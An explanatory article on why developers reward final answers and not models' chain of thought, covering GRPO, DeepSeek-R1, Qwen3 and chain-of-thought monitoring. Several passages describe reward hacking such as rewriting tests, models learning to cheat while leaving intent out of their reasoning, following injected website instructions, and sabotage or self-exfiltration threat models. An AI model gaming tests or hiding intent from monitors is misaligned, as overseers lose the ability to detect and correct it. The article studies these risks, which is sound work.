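# Why language models are usually not trained directly on their own chain of thought

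## What training a model on its chain of thought can mean

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called the chain of thought, before it answers. Whatever follows the chain of thought, such as a reply to a user or an action on a computer, is the final output. Developers spend heavily on training these models to reason well, but most avoid the seemingly obvious method of reading the chain of thought and rewarding the model for what it wrote there.

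Researchers disagree about whether to train the chain of thought directly, and those who advise against it have different reasons. Some think that rewarding right answers is enough, and that scoring the steps adds little benefit for the resources it takes. Others want to read the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and fear that rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good will teach it to write such reasoning regardless of what it then does. Still others think developers should train the reasoning.

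Loose wording makes this dispute harder to follow. In a note added to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the safety document that accompanies the model's release), Anthropic (2025) referred to "our practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". Taken literally, that would rule out ordinary reinforcement learning, which changes a model's reasoning at every update. Developers usually refrain from something narrower, which takes some technical background to explain.

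A language model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often one token and a rare word several. Given all the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This procedure produces both the chain of thought and the answer. Because the model computes each new probability from all the earlier tokens, including the chain of thought, what it writes in its reasoning can change the answer.

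Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities. In the first and largest phase, developers adjust the parameters to make each actual next token in existing text more probable. Reinforcement learning comes later and uses text that the model writes itself. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, gives each piece of writing a number, the reward. Developers then adjust the parameters to make high-reward text more probable and low-reward text less probable.

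### From prompting trick to training target

Chain of thought first became famous as a prompting method that needed no training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before a question, without changing the model's parameters. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each. An ordinary prompt would give only the answer, 11, but theirs also explained that two cans of three make six, and that five plus six is 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys six more. It answered 27 after the ordinary prompt, but after the worked examples it wrote out the subtraction and addition and got the correct answer, nine.

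On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this was enough for Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, to beat the previous best system, which other researchers had built by specially training GPT-3. Wei and colleagues also tested whether the content and position of the reasoning mattered. Accuracy stayed about where it was without any reasoning when the model printed a row of dots instead, and also when the reasoning came after the answer, so the gain depended on steps that had content and came first. It also depended on model size. Models much below 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical chains and often did worse than when they answered straight away.

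This is the source of the idea that chain of thought is something a user adds at inference time, after the model has been trained, to improve its answers. On that view, the question of training the reasoning hardly arises. But the view was incomplete even in 2022, since Wei and colleagues cited earlier work that had trained models on written-out reasoning. They objected to that approach because good reasoning was expensive to produce in bulk.

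That description fits current models poorly. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI states that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. This training changes the character of the reasoning text as well as its quality. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) contrasts these models with a chat model that thinks "step by step" because a user asked it to. The chat model's steps are part of its reply, so they are held to the same standards of helpfulness and harmlessness as everything else it writes. Standard reinforcement learning instead searches for whatever reasoning best leads to a high-reward answer.

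### Three routes to the reasoning tokens

Write $x$ for the question, $c$ for the chain of thought and $y$ for the final output. The probability that the model writes a particular $c$ and then a particular $y$ is the product of its probabilities for each token in turn. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which splits into a part for the reasoning and a part for the answer:

$$\log p(c,y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(c_t \mid x, c_{<t}) + \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})$$

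Here $c_{<t}$ means the reasoning tokens before the $t$-th. The two parts of the sum are written $\log p(c \mid x)$ and $\log p(y \mid x,c)$ for short. The gradient, $\nabla$, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest. Every method below moves the parameters along the gradient of this sum. The methods differ in who wrote the text and in the number that multiplies the gradient.

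With imitation training, also known as supervised fine-tuning, somebody supplies the reasoning $c^*$ and the answer $y^*$, and training makes both more probable:

$$\nabla J_{\text{imitation}} = \nabla \log p(c^* \mid x) + \nabla \log p(y^* \mid x, c^*)$$

The multiplier is 1 for every token in the example, so training gives a clever step and a pointless digression the same weight. The examples can come from people, another model, or the model being trained. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trains a model on rationales it generated itself.

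An outcome reward is a reward $R(y)$ computed from the final output alone, for instance 1 if the answer matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't. This is the recipe that DeepSeek-R1, an openly released Chinese model, made famous in 2025. The aim is to maximise the average reward over everything the model might write, which is the sum of $p(c,y \mid x)\,R(y)$ over all possible texts. Only $p$ depends on the parameters, and $\nabla p$ equals $p\,\nabla \log p$. The gradient is therefore also an average over the model's own texts, written $\mathbb{E}$:

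$$\nabla J_{\text{outcome}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(y)\,\big(\nabla \log p(c \mid x) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x, c)\big)\big]$$

Even when the reward depends only on the answer, training still acts on the chain of thought, because the same reward multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability, in the reasoning as well as the answer. Zelikman and colleagues wrote down this formula with a reward of 1 or 0. They noted that the zeros remove the failed attempts, so the model imitates its own successful reasoning, which makes reinforcement in this case close to imitation. The main term in the training loss of *C-GRPO* (2026), a much more recent method, has the same form. It multiplies one number per sample by the log-probabilities of all the tokens the model wrote.

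*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning under this kind of training as "not directly supervised" but optimised indirectly, through its contribution to a rewarded answer. It compares the reasoning to a network's activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network. This is a fair description of the reward but a little misleading about the update, which acts on the reasoning tokens as directly as on any others.

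Grading the chain of thought means letting the reward depend on the reasoning too, so that $R(y)$ becomes $R(c,y)$:

$$\nabla J_{\text{graded}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(c,y)\,\big(\nabla \log p(c \mid x) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x, c)\big)\big]$$

The rest of the formula stays the same. Korbak and colleagues list some things a developer might want such a reward to encourage, including valid steps, a certain style and the absence of offensive content. They also list brevity, which is a borderline case because a program can count tokens without reading them.

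The best-known form of grading is a process reward, which scores each step of the reasoning, typically for whether it is correct. The scorer is often a process reward model, a separate model trained to do this. Scoring each step also allows tokens in the same solution to have different multipliers. Commonly, each token gets credit for the steps that end at or after it, so a mistake in the last step lowers the multipliers of all the tokens leading up to it, while a good first step has no effect on the multipliers of tokens in later steps.

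Imitation and outcome rewards are routine, and both change the reasoning. Developers usually avoid grading the chain of thought, and they report it as a fault when it happens by accident. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), quotes Anthropic's admission that its training had "unintentionally exposed" chains of thought to the calculation of rewards, and he discusses it under the heading of safety process failures.

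Developers usually avoid training on the chain of thought because they worry about reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what it was meant to measure. For example, a coding model rewarded for the number of tests passed can rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. Outcome rewards already allow this kind of hacking, and grading the reasoning adds another way to do it, because the model can also gain by writing text that the grader scores highly.

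### Docking half a point for a phrase

A small calculation shows what changes when the reasoning enters the reward. Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that has the model attempt the same question several times and compares the attempts with each other. The multiplier for each attempt is its advantage. *TreeAdv* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

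A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero and makes no difference here. The same $A_i$ applies to every token of attempt $i$.

Suppose the model writes four solutions to a mathematics problem. Only the first two reach the right answer, so an outcome reward gives 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. Now suppose the second solution contains the phrase "I'll just guess", and the developer subtracts half a point for it. The rewards become 1, 0.5, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.415.

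| Solution | Reward for the answer alone | Advantage | Reward after the deduction | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: right | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.51 |
| 2: right, "I'll just guess" | 1 | +1 | 0.5 | +0.30 |
| 3: wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.90 |
| 4: wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.90 |

Before the deduction, a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound derivation. This is a weakness of outcome rewards, though how much it matters depends on how often a model reaches the right answer by luck. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led LaMDA, an older Google model, to correct answers, and found that two had reached them by coincidence.

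In this update, the second solution still has a positive advantage after the deduction, so its own contribution still pushes the phrase's probability up, at less than a third of the previous strength. The model learns to avoid the phrase because the first solution gets a larger push. Suppose the two correct solutions begin with identical words and diverge at one point, where the model is equally likely to write the phrase (treated here as a single token) or start a derivation. Under the answer-only reward, the two pushes cancel at that point and the probabilities stay equal. After the deduction, the derivation gets a push of 1.51 and the phrase gets 0.30. Since probabilities must add up to one, the phrase becomes less likely. The net push on the raw score from which the model computes the phrase's probability is 0.5 × (0.30 − 1.51), or about −0.60, compared with zero before the deduction.

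The deduction is also imprecise. It lowers the advantage of the whole second solution, including any correct arithmetic, and raises the advantage of the first, even though the first is unchanged. The phrase becomes the common factor among the penalized solutions only over many questions, as it appears alongside different text.

That kind of averaging also happens without any grading of the reasoning. If solutions 1, 2 and 3 all open with the same step, then under the answer-only reward that step receives +1, +1 and −1, which total +1. A step that occurs only in the two wrong solutions receives −2. The update behaves rather as if someone had scored each step by how well the solutions containing it turned out. Sullivan and Koller prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with an outcome reward is equivalent to training with a process reward estimated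 from its own samples. So an outcome reward can give quite detailed guidance about steps, but it still isn't grading in the sense that matters here, because a step's wording affects the reward only through the answers that follow.

The penalty has the strongest effect on problems the model has already mastered. If all four solutions are right, an outcome reward gives four equal scores, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If one solution then loses half a point for containing the phrase, its advantage becomes −1.73, while the other three get +0.58. The update now pushes strongly against a correct solution solely because it contains the phrase. Making the penalty smaller doesn't help, because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards, so a deduction of 0.05 gives practically the same advantages as one of 0.5. This happens partly because the rewards are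 scaled within each group. *C-GRPO* divides by a spread measured across the whole batch of questions, so a small penalty on an easy question would normally stay small.

The model learns that solutions without "I'll just guess" score better. It can avoid the penalty by working the problem out properly or by guessing without saying so, and both earn the same reward.

### Faithful, legible, monitorable

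Whether silent guessing would matter depends on what people want from a chain of thought, and they want several things that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how well the chain of thought reflects what actually produced the answer. Legibility is how well a human or another model can follow it. Monitorability is how well a reader can use it to learn relevant facts about the model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated.

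Korbak and colleagues suggest different measurements for each property. A second model can assess readability by judging how clear and coherent the text is. An experimenter can test whether the reasoning has any causal role by altering it and seeing if the answer changes. This comes close to testing faithfulness, but reasoning can influence an answer and still leave out the main influence on it. The direct way to measure monitorability is to run a monitor on a misbehaving model and count what it catches.

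A chain of thought can be legible without showing why the model gave its answer. Suppose a user adds a note to a multiple-choice question saying that B looks right. The model picks B because of the note, then writes a tidy derivation of B that never mentions it. The derivation is easy to follow, but it gives the wrong account of where the answer came from, so a monitor can't use it to tell whether the user's opinion swayed the model.

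A model might also reason in a private shorthand that means nothing to anyone else. Changing one symbol would change the answer accordingly, because the model is calculating with the symbols. That chain of thought is faithful, but no outsider can read it or use it to check on the model. No known commercial model is close to this extreme, though there has been some movement in that direction. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

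Reasoning can also be monitorable without having the other two properties, though the example is more contrived. Suppose a coding model produces jumbled reasoning that has no effect on the program it writes, but one odd word tends to appear whenever the model has tampered with the tests. Deleting the word would change nothing, and nobody could follow the text around it, but a monitor that has learned the pattern can still catch the tampering. This counts as monitorability because OpenAI defines the term as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. Monitorability therefore depends on both the monitor and the model. A more capable monitor can get more out of the same text, and OpenAI found that larger monitors generally did.

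This distinction matters for current models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI looked for reasoning hidden inside innocent-seeming text and saw no evidence of it. As far as anyone can tell, the problem with Astra's chain of thought is more that it leaves things out than that it has become a code, and a test of legibility alone could easily miss the omissions.

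## The case for rewarding only the final answer

The simplest argument against grading the chain of thought is that a program can check many answers efficiently and reliably, but nobody has an equally efficient and reliable way to check the reasoning behind them. This argument does not depend on monitoring. Developers who find it persuasive reward the right answer and leave the model to work out how to reach it.

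### Answers are easier to check than steps

A program can check a model's answer to a mathematics problem by comparing it with a known answer, and can check the model's code by running it on a set of tests. Engineers call rewards based on such checks verifiable rewards. The main alternative is a learned reward, which comes from a second model trained on human judgements. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, recommends verifiable rewards wherever the task allows them. They give the same answer the same score every time, require almost no computation, and let the developer know exactly what they encourage. A learned reward only approximates what people want, so training can lead the first model to give answers that the second wrongly scores highly.

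Reasoning is much harder to check with a program. A long solution may contain a false start that the model later abandons, or a correct step that doesn't help reach the answer, and no reference solution shows how much credit each step deserves. Developers must therefore use human graders, who are slow, or a learned grader, which has the weaknesses just described.

Rewarding only the final answer also leaves a model free to find its own methods. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, proposes that training on human solutions limits a model to human methods, and adds that these solutions often omit the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn. Rewarding steps because they look sensible to a grader could similarly discourage a method that works but that the grader would never have chosen.

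### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek applied this idea in R1-Zero, an experimental model released alongside R1 in January 2025 and described in Nature that September. It started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had been through only the first phase of training, on existing text. Developers would normally have fine-tuned the model on worked examples next, but DeepSeek went straight to reinforcement learning. It used a short template to tell the model to reason before answering, but gave no advice on how to reason.

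At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. A program gave every attempt two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the reference or the code passed its tests. The format reward depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. Part of the reward therefore depended on where the chain of thought appeared, but the program did not evaluate its content.

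GRPO turned these rewards into advantages, as in the earlier example with four solutions. Because it divides by the spread of the rewards, rare outcomes get large advantages. Suppose that on a hard question all 16 attempts have the right format but only one has the right answer. That attempt gets an advantage of +3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26 each, so the update strongly favors whatever the successful attempt did. If fifteen are right, they get +0.26 each and the single failure gets −3.87. Two restraints kept training stable: a limit on how much a single update could gain by changing a response's probability, and a small penalty for drifting from a recent copy of the model.

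Training lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while the average human competitor scored 37.8%. The model's reasoning also gradually grew to thousands of tokens, although longer reasoning earned no extra reward. Words such as "mistake", "check" and "wait" became five to seven times as common.

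DeepSeek's researchers describe an "aha moment" in which their model learned to rethink its work. The model almost never used the word "wait" early in training, but its use spiked after step 8,000. At around step 8,200, the researchers also doubled the maximum length of an attempt, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. They credit that change with a jump in both response length and accuracy, so the longer limit may explain some of the apparent discovery.

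The base model may also have learned much of this behaviour before reinforcement learning began. Its training text included a lot of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. To check whether the behaviour was copied from earlier reasoning models, DeepSeek applied the same method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. Copied reasoning is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though the reward may still have strengthened habits the model picked up from ordinary text.

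### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek used a less pure recipe for R1, the model it intended people to use. It returned to the base model and alternated imitation training with reinforcement learning. The first examples came from R1-Zero's own correct solutions, which human annotators and another language model rewrote in a more conversational style. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for each stage:

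| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 (%) | CNMO 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 88.1 | 1444 | 46.6 |
| R1 Dev1 | Imitation of a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 1534 | 71.7 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 1687 | 72.0 |
| R1 Dev3 | Imitation of about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 1746 | 78.1 |
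| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8 | 78.8 | 2029 | 83.3 |

R1 scored far higher than R1-Zero on Codeforces, a programming competition site, and on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but nine points lower on CNMO, a Chinese mathematics olympiad. This is only weak evidence that unconstrained reasoning helps with mathematics, because R1-Zero's training used 101,000 GPU hours and R1's only 41,000. R1 may have scored lower on CNMO just because it was trained less.

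R1-Zero learned from answers alone, but R1, which people often cite as the example, was also trained partly on grades of its chain of thought. R1's training rewarded it for keeping its reasoning in one language. For general tasks, DeepSeek showed a learned helpfulness grader only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but the harmlessness grader evaluated the reasoning as well.

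### Why DeepSeek gave up on process reward models

DeepSeek tried rewarding individual reasoning steps before it settled on rewarding final answers. The supplement to the Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), lists process reward models among the approaches that failed early in R1's development. One difficulty was deciding what counts as a step. General reasoning isn't divided into natural units the way a proof with numbered lines is, and a single sentence can contain an assumption, a calculation and a conclusion.

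Even when the steps are marked out, a person or a model has to judge whether each one is correct. DeepSeek's researchers found that models might not label steps well enough, and that human labelling would not scale. They also wrote that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking". When the model being trained learns to exploit the grader, the developer has to retrain the grader, which takes more compute and complicates training.

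The published evidence doesn't show that process reward models "inevitably" lead to reward hacking. The supplement's example of reward hacking involves a helpfulness grader, whose scores kept rising over several hundred training steps while the model's performance on Codeforces problems fell. This is a good reason to distrust learned graders in general, but it doesn't show that grading reasoning steps is worse than having a learned model grade finished answers. The researchers give no measurements for the process reward models they tried, and they say their failure doesn't prove that the approach can't work. They found such models useful for choosing among finished answers, but said the gains in large-scale training were too small to justify the extra computing.

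*Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave a different reason for avoiding step rewards. It was published in the same month as R1. A step grader would penalise a mistake partway through a problem, even if the model then noticed it and recovered. But in recovering, the model practises a skill that long problems require, and it earns full reward when only the final answer counts.

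For the same reason, Du and colleagues did not use a value function, a learned estimate of how well an unfinished solution will turn out. DeepSeek's researchers also distrust such estimates for long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, goes further, stating that self-correction would not emerge if rewards micromanaged each step. That seems too strong, because a process reward could count a successful correction as a good step. The objection applies mainly to graders that punish every error and give no credit for fixing it.

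### What later developers kept

R1's scores are now mostly of historical interest, but other developers kept its basic method, including Alibaba for Qwen3 in April 2025. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the reasoning stage used GRPO on only 3,995 questions, each paired with a verifier. The largest model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 steps. R1-Zero took far more steps, but Qwen3 had a head start because it had already been trained to imitate long worked solutions.

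The Qwen team checked the reasoning in those solutions as well as the answers. It removed solutions that had wrong answers, repeated themselves heavily, contradicted their own summaries or showed obvious guesswork. A solution containing "I'll just guess", the phrase in the earlier example, could easily have failed this filter. The team therefore selected for good reasoning before reinforcement learning began, even though the later verifiers scored only the results.

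*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, also bases its reinforcement learning on checking answers against known solutions. It extends these rewards from mathematics to more general subjects. It also removes the step in GRPO that divides by the spread of rewards, because the developers consider the extra weight this step gives to very easy and very hard questions a bias. In the example with one right answer among 16, the successful attempt would get +0.94 instead of +3.87.

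For small models, however, imitation can work better than learning from answers. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. The same base model reached 72.6% after imitating text generated with R1, without any reinforcement learning. The Qwen team also trained its smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, and reports that this took only a tenth of the GPU hours of its full training process. Outcome rewards are still needed, since some model has to find the good reasoning first, but many small reasoning models learned largely by copying reasoning text.

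### Problems its supporters concede

An outcome reward carries very little information about a long attempt. Late in R1-Zero's training, the 16 attempts at a question could run to about a million tokens in total, and the accuracy reward gave only 16 right-or-wrong scores. Sullivan and Koller's proof suggests that comparing attempts can still reveal which steps tend to help, but only if some attempts succeed and others fail, because the model learns nothing from a group with equal rewards.

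Developers therefore need questions that the model can sometimes answer. The Olmo team drops groups of attempts that all receive the same reward, and the Qwen team chose questions as hard as possible but still learnable. The starting model also matters. DeepSeek's first experiments, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models' responses became repetitive as they grew longer.

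Giving partial credit for the answer can help without grading the reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three rewards for a model with 0.8 billion parameters that answered questions using a search tool. Requiring an exact match gave the worst results in all three training runs, even when success was measured by exact matches. Rewarding word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one did better. Partial credit makes the signal less sparse, but it still doesn't show where in a long attempt the model went wrong.

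Checking an answer can be slow. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering when training R1 because evaluating each attempt took so long. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam whose answers take almost no time to check, R1 scored 79.8% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.2%.

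Another problem is that flawed reasoning can reach the right answer. A model choosing at random among four options would be right a quarter of the time. Du and colleagues removed multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions from Kimi's training for this reason. DeepSeek also left out proofs, because they are hard to check, but it kept 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. The Qwen team tried to discourage guessing by excluding questions that another model could answer without a chain of thought, though it applied this filter to its imitation examples.

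Choosing questions carefully makes lucky answers less common, but a model can still get a hard problem right through errors that cancel out. One possible check is to have a second model predict the answer from the question and the written reasoning, as *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) does. If the second model predicts a different answer, the reasoning may be incomplete or wrong. Rewarding a model for passing this test would mean grading its chain of thought.

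The argument that final answers are easy to check is also weak when no program can recognise a good answer, as with an essay. For some questions that fall in between, the Qwen team had a language model compare responses with reference answers, and DeepSeek's researchers found that this works well when the correct answer is a phrase or a sentence. For open-ended writing, both teams used rewards learned from preferences. DeepSeek used these only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because training with them for longer risked reward hacking. For tasks without a dependable reward, it relied on human-annotated examples.

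## The case for leaving reasoning unsupervised so that it can be monitored

Rewarding only the final answer is practical, but it teaches a model to cheat whenever cheating produces a passing answer. Many safety researchers hope to catch this by reading the chain of thought. They want developers to leave the reasoning ungraded even where grading it would be easy and accurate, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good could learn to leave out evidence of cheating.

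Monitoring is mostly automated. A monitor, usually another language model, reads the chain of thought and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or examine it more closely.

### What an answer-only reward ignores

Suppose a coding task gives 1 point if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time, so it scores 0.6 on average. Rewriting the tests always scores 1, so training pushes the model towards cheating. The score is the same whether or not the model first writes "I'll change the tests".

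Now suppose the developer deducts half a point whenever a grader finds that sentence in the reasoning. Open cheating then scores 0.5, which is less than honest work, but the model can still score 1 by cheating and leaving the sentence out.

Korbak and colleagues describe ungraded reasoning as a latent variable in the model's computation. In statistics, this is a quantity that helps to produce the data but that nobody observes directly. Here the final output is the only thing the reward depends on, and the chain of thought is the unobserved quantity behind it. In the notation used earlier, the probability of an output is a sum over every chain of thought that could lead to it:

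$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, c)$$

The average reward for a question is then

$$\sum_y R(y)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The chain of thought $c$ doesn't appear in the second formula. Any change to the reasoning that leaves the probability of every output the same also leaves the average reward the same, so tidier reasoning raises the reward only if it leads to better outputs. Developers train the model to produce acceptable-looking outputs, for instance by penalising a reply that announces a plan to deceive the user. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the reasoning may contain things the model has been trained not to show in its outputs, including an intent to misbehave. The network's activations may contain them too, but are much harder for people to read.

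Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the same argument in *An Alien Mind* (2026), writing that a chain of thought that nobody supervises has "no direct incentive in training to hide any misaligned ideas". An indirect incentive could still exist, because the same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer can affect the reasoning. He also concedes that a bad tendency may never show up in the reasoning if the model can act on it without reasoning.

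Rewarding only the answer gives the model no incentive to hide things in its reasoning, but no incentive to write them down either. A model could cheat without mentioning it simply because it had no need to. Supporters of monitoring therefore still need a reason to expect the reasoning to be informative.

### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that a model can't succeed at hard enough tasks without writing out its reasoning. This follows from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer processes text through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The model can send a later layer's result back to the first layer only by writing a token and reading it again.

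If each layer counts as one step, a model with 100 layers can carry out at most 100 steps in a row before choosing its next token. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, it can carry out about 100,000 steps in a row, but that sequence has to pass through the written tokens. The chain of thought serves as working memory, like the paper on which a person does long division.

This shows only that some necessary information passes through the text, not that anyone can understand it, since a model could in principle give the words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues expect the text to be understandable because models learn from enormous amounts of human writing in the first phase of training and pick up a strong tendency to use words as people do. They call the combination the externalized reasoning property, meaning that transformers must use the chain of thought as working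 memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that humans can understand it by default.

This becomes a safety argument only if the most dangerous actions are also difficult. Sabotage, or a model copying itself out of the developer's control, would probably take planning and some effort to avoid detection. In July 2025 Korbak and colleagues thought AI systems were unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated cyberattack, but that is out of date. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

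Even on a hard task, though, the harmful part may require little reasoning. Writing a complicated program takes a lot of reasoning, but deciding to leave a flaw in it might take very little. The chain of thought could then contain pages of ordinary engineering and no mention of the decision. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

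The second reason is propensity, meaning that models often think out loud even when they don't need to, and can be explicit about what they are doing. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning models commonly stated their intention to subvert a task before doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack." Korbak and colleagues mention another model that explained it was transferring money because a website had told it to. In a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) added that models struggle to suppress information even when instructed to.

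These two grounds support different conclusions. If a dangerous task requires legible reasoning, and a monitor reads all of it and finds nothing, that is fairly good evidence that the model isn't attempting the task. If the model merely tends to think out loud, reasoning that reveals an attempt is still useful, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model isn't making one. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far is due to each.

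Schulz (2025) builds the necessity argument into a proposed safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The developer would first show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it works without a chain of thought, and then that monitoring can detect any dangerous capability the chain of thought adds. The first part is attractive because a developer can test it by running the usual capability tests with the reasoning switched off. But it will no longer hold once a model becomes dangerous without written reasoning, however well the monitor works.

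### What the position paper asks of developers

In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues make milder recommendations than a ban on grading the chain of thought. They ask developers to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards for as long as the tests are useful, and consider the scores when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. For example, if monitorability drops during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. A developer who adopts a new architecture without readable reasoning might have to explain that choice in the system card.

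Some of this has happened. OpenAI published a set of monitorability evaluations in December 2025, and *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets along with code for computing the main score. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under the European Union's code of practice, the requested reporting takes the form of a filing to the EU's AI Office.

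The paper also describes uses of monitoring that don't depend on catching a model misbehaving. Reasoning can reveal that a model has memorised a test question, has run into a bug in the testing software, or has detected that it is being tested. It can also indicate a model's goals before the model has done anything wrong. Grading the reasoning could make it less useful for all of these purposes, even those unrelated to the grading.

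### Why OpenAI hides its models' reasoning

OpenAI had adopted the main idea almost a year before the position paper, when it announced its first reasoning model, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024). The company wanted to be able to monitor the chain of thought in future, for instance for signs that the model was manipulating the user. It wrote that this would work only if the model was free to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the chain of thought.

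That left OpenAI with reasoning that might contain unacceptable content, which it did not want to show users, so it hid the raw text and showed a summary written by a model. It also trained o1 to repeat in its answer any useful ideas from the reasoning. A developer could show the raw text and still keep it out of the reward, but would then have a strong reason to train away offensive or alarming passages that millions of people could read.

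The safety section of the o1 announcement makes it hard to tell how far OpenAI left the model's reasoning unsupervised. OpenAI reported that "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought" was an effective way to teach the model human values. It had taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them. On a set of difficult harmful prompts, o1-preview responded safely 93.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o, an earlier model that did not reason before answering.

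This looks like training policy compliance onto the chain of thought, which OpenAI said a few paragraphs later that it could not do. Both statements can be true if OpenAI taught the model the rules by training it to imitate examples of reasoning that discussed them, and then didn't base any reward on whether the model's own reasoning complied. OpenAI didn't explain the method in the announcement. The 2024 wording was broader than a rule against grading the chain of thought, and OpenAI has since stated the rule more narrowly.

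In March 2025 OpenAI advised other developers against "applying strong optimization pressure directly" to the reasoning of leading models, a recommendation Mowshowitz quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. OpenAI had found that such pressure could improve performance in the short run but could also lead a model to hide its intent. The company presented the advice as provisional and hoped that later research would find a way to optimise reasoning without this drawback.

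Pachocki gave the most explicit account of the original decision two years after o1. He writes that OpenAI deliberately hid o1-preview's reasoning so that the company would not later come under pressure to supervise that reasoning. In a footnote, he gives a secondary reason, which was to prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. He says monitorability was explicitly the bigger priority throughout.

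The secondary reason is commercially strong. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model learned far more from imitating R1's text than from its own reinforcement learning, so a competitor could gain a lot from reading o1's reasoning. The 2024 announcement had listed competitive advantage among the factors, alongside user experience and monitoring, without ranking them. Either motive would explain hiding the text, so that decision can't show which mattered more. The rule against grading is better evidence for Pachocki's account, because a company worried only about copying could have hidden the reasoning and still graded it.

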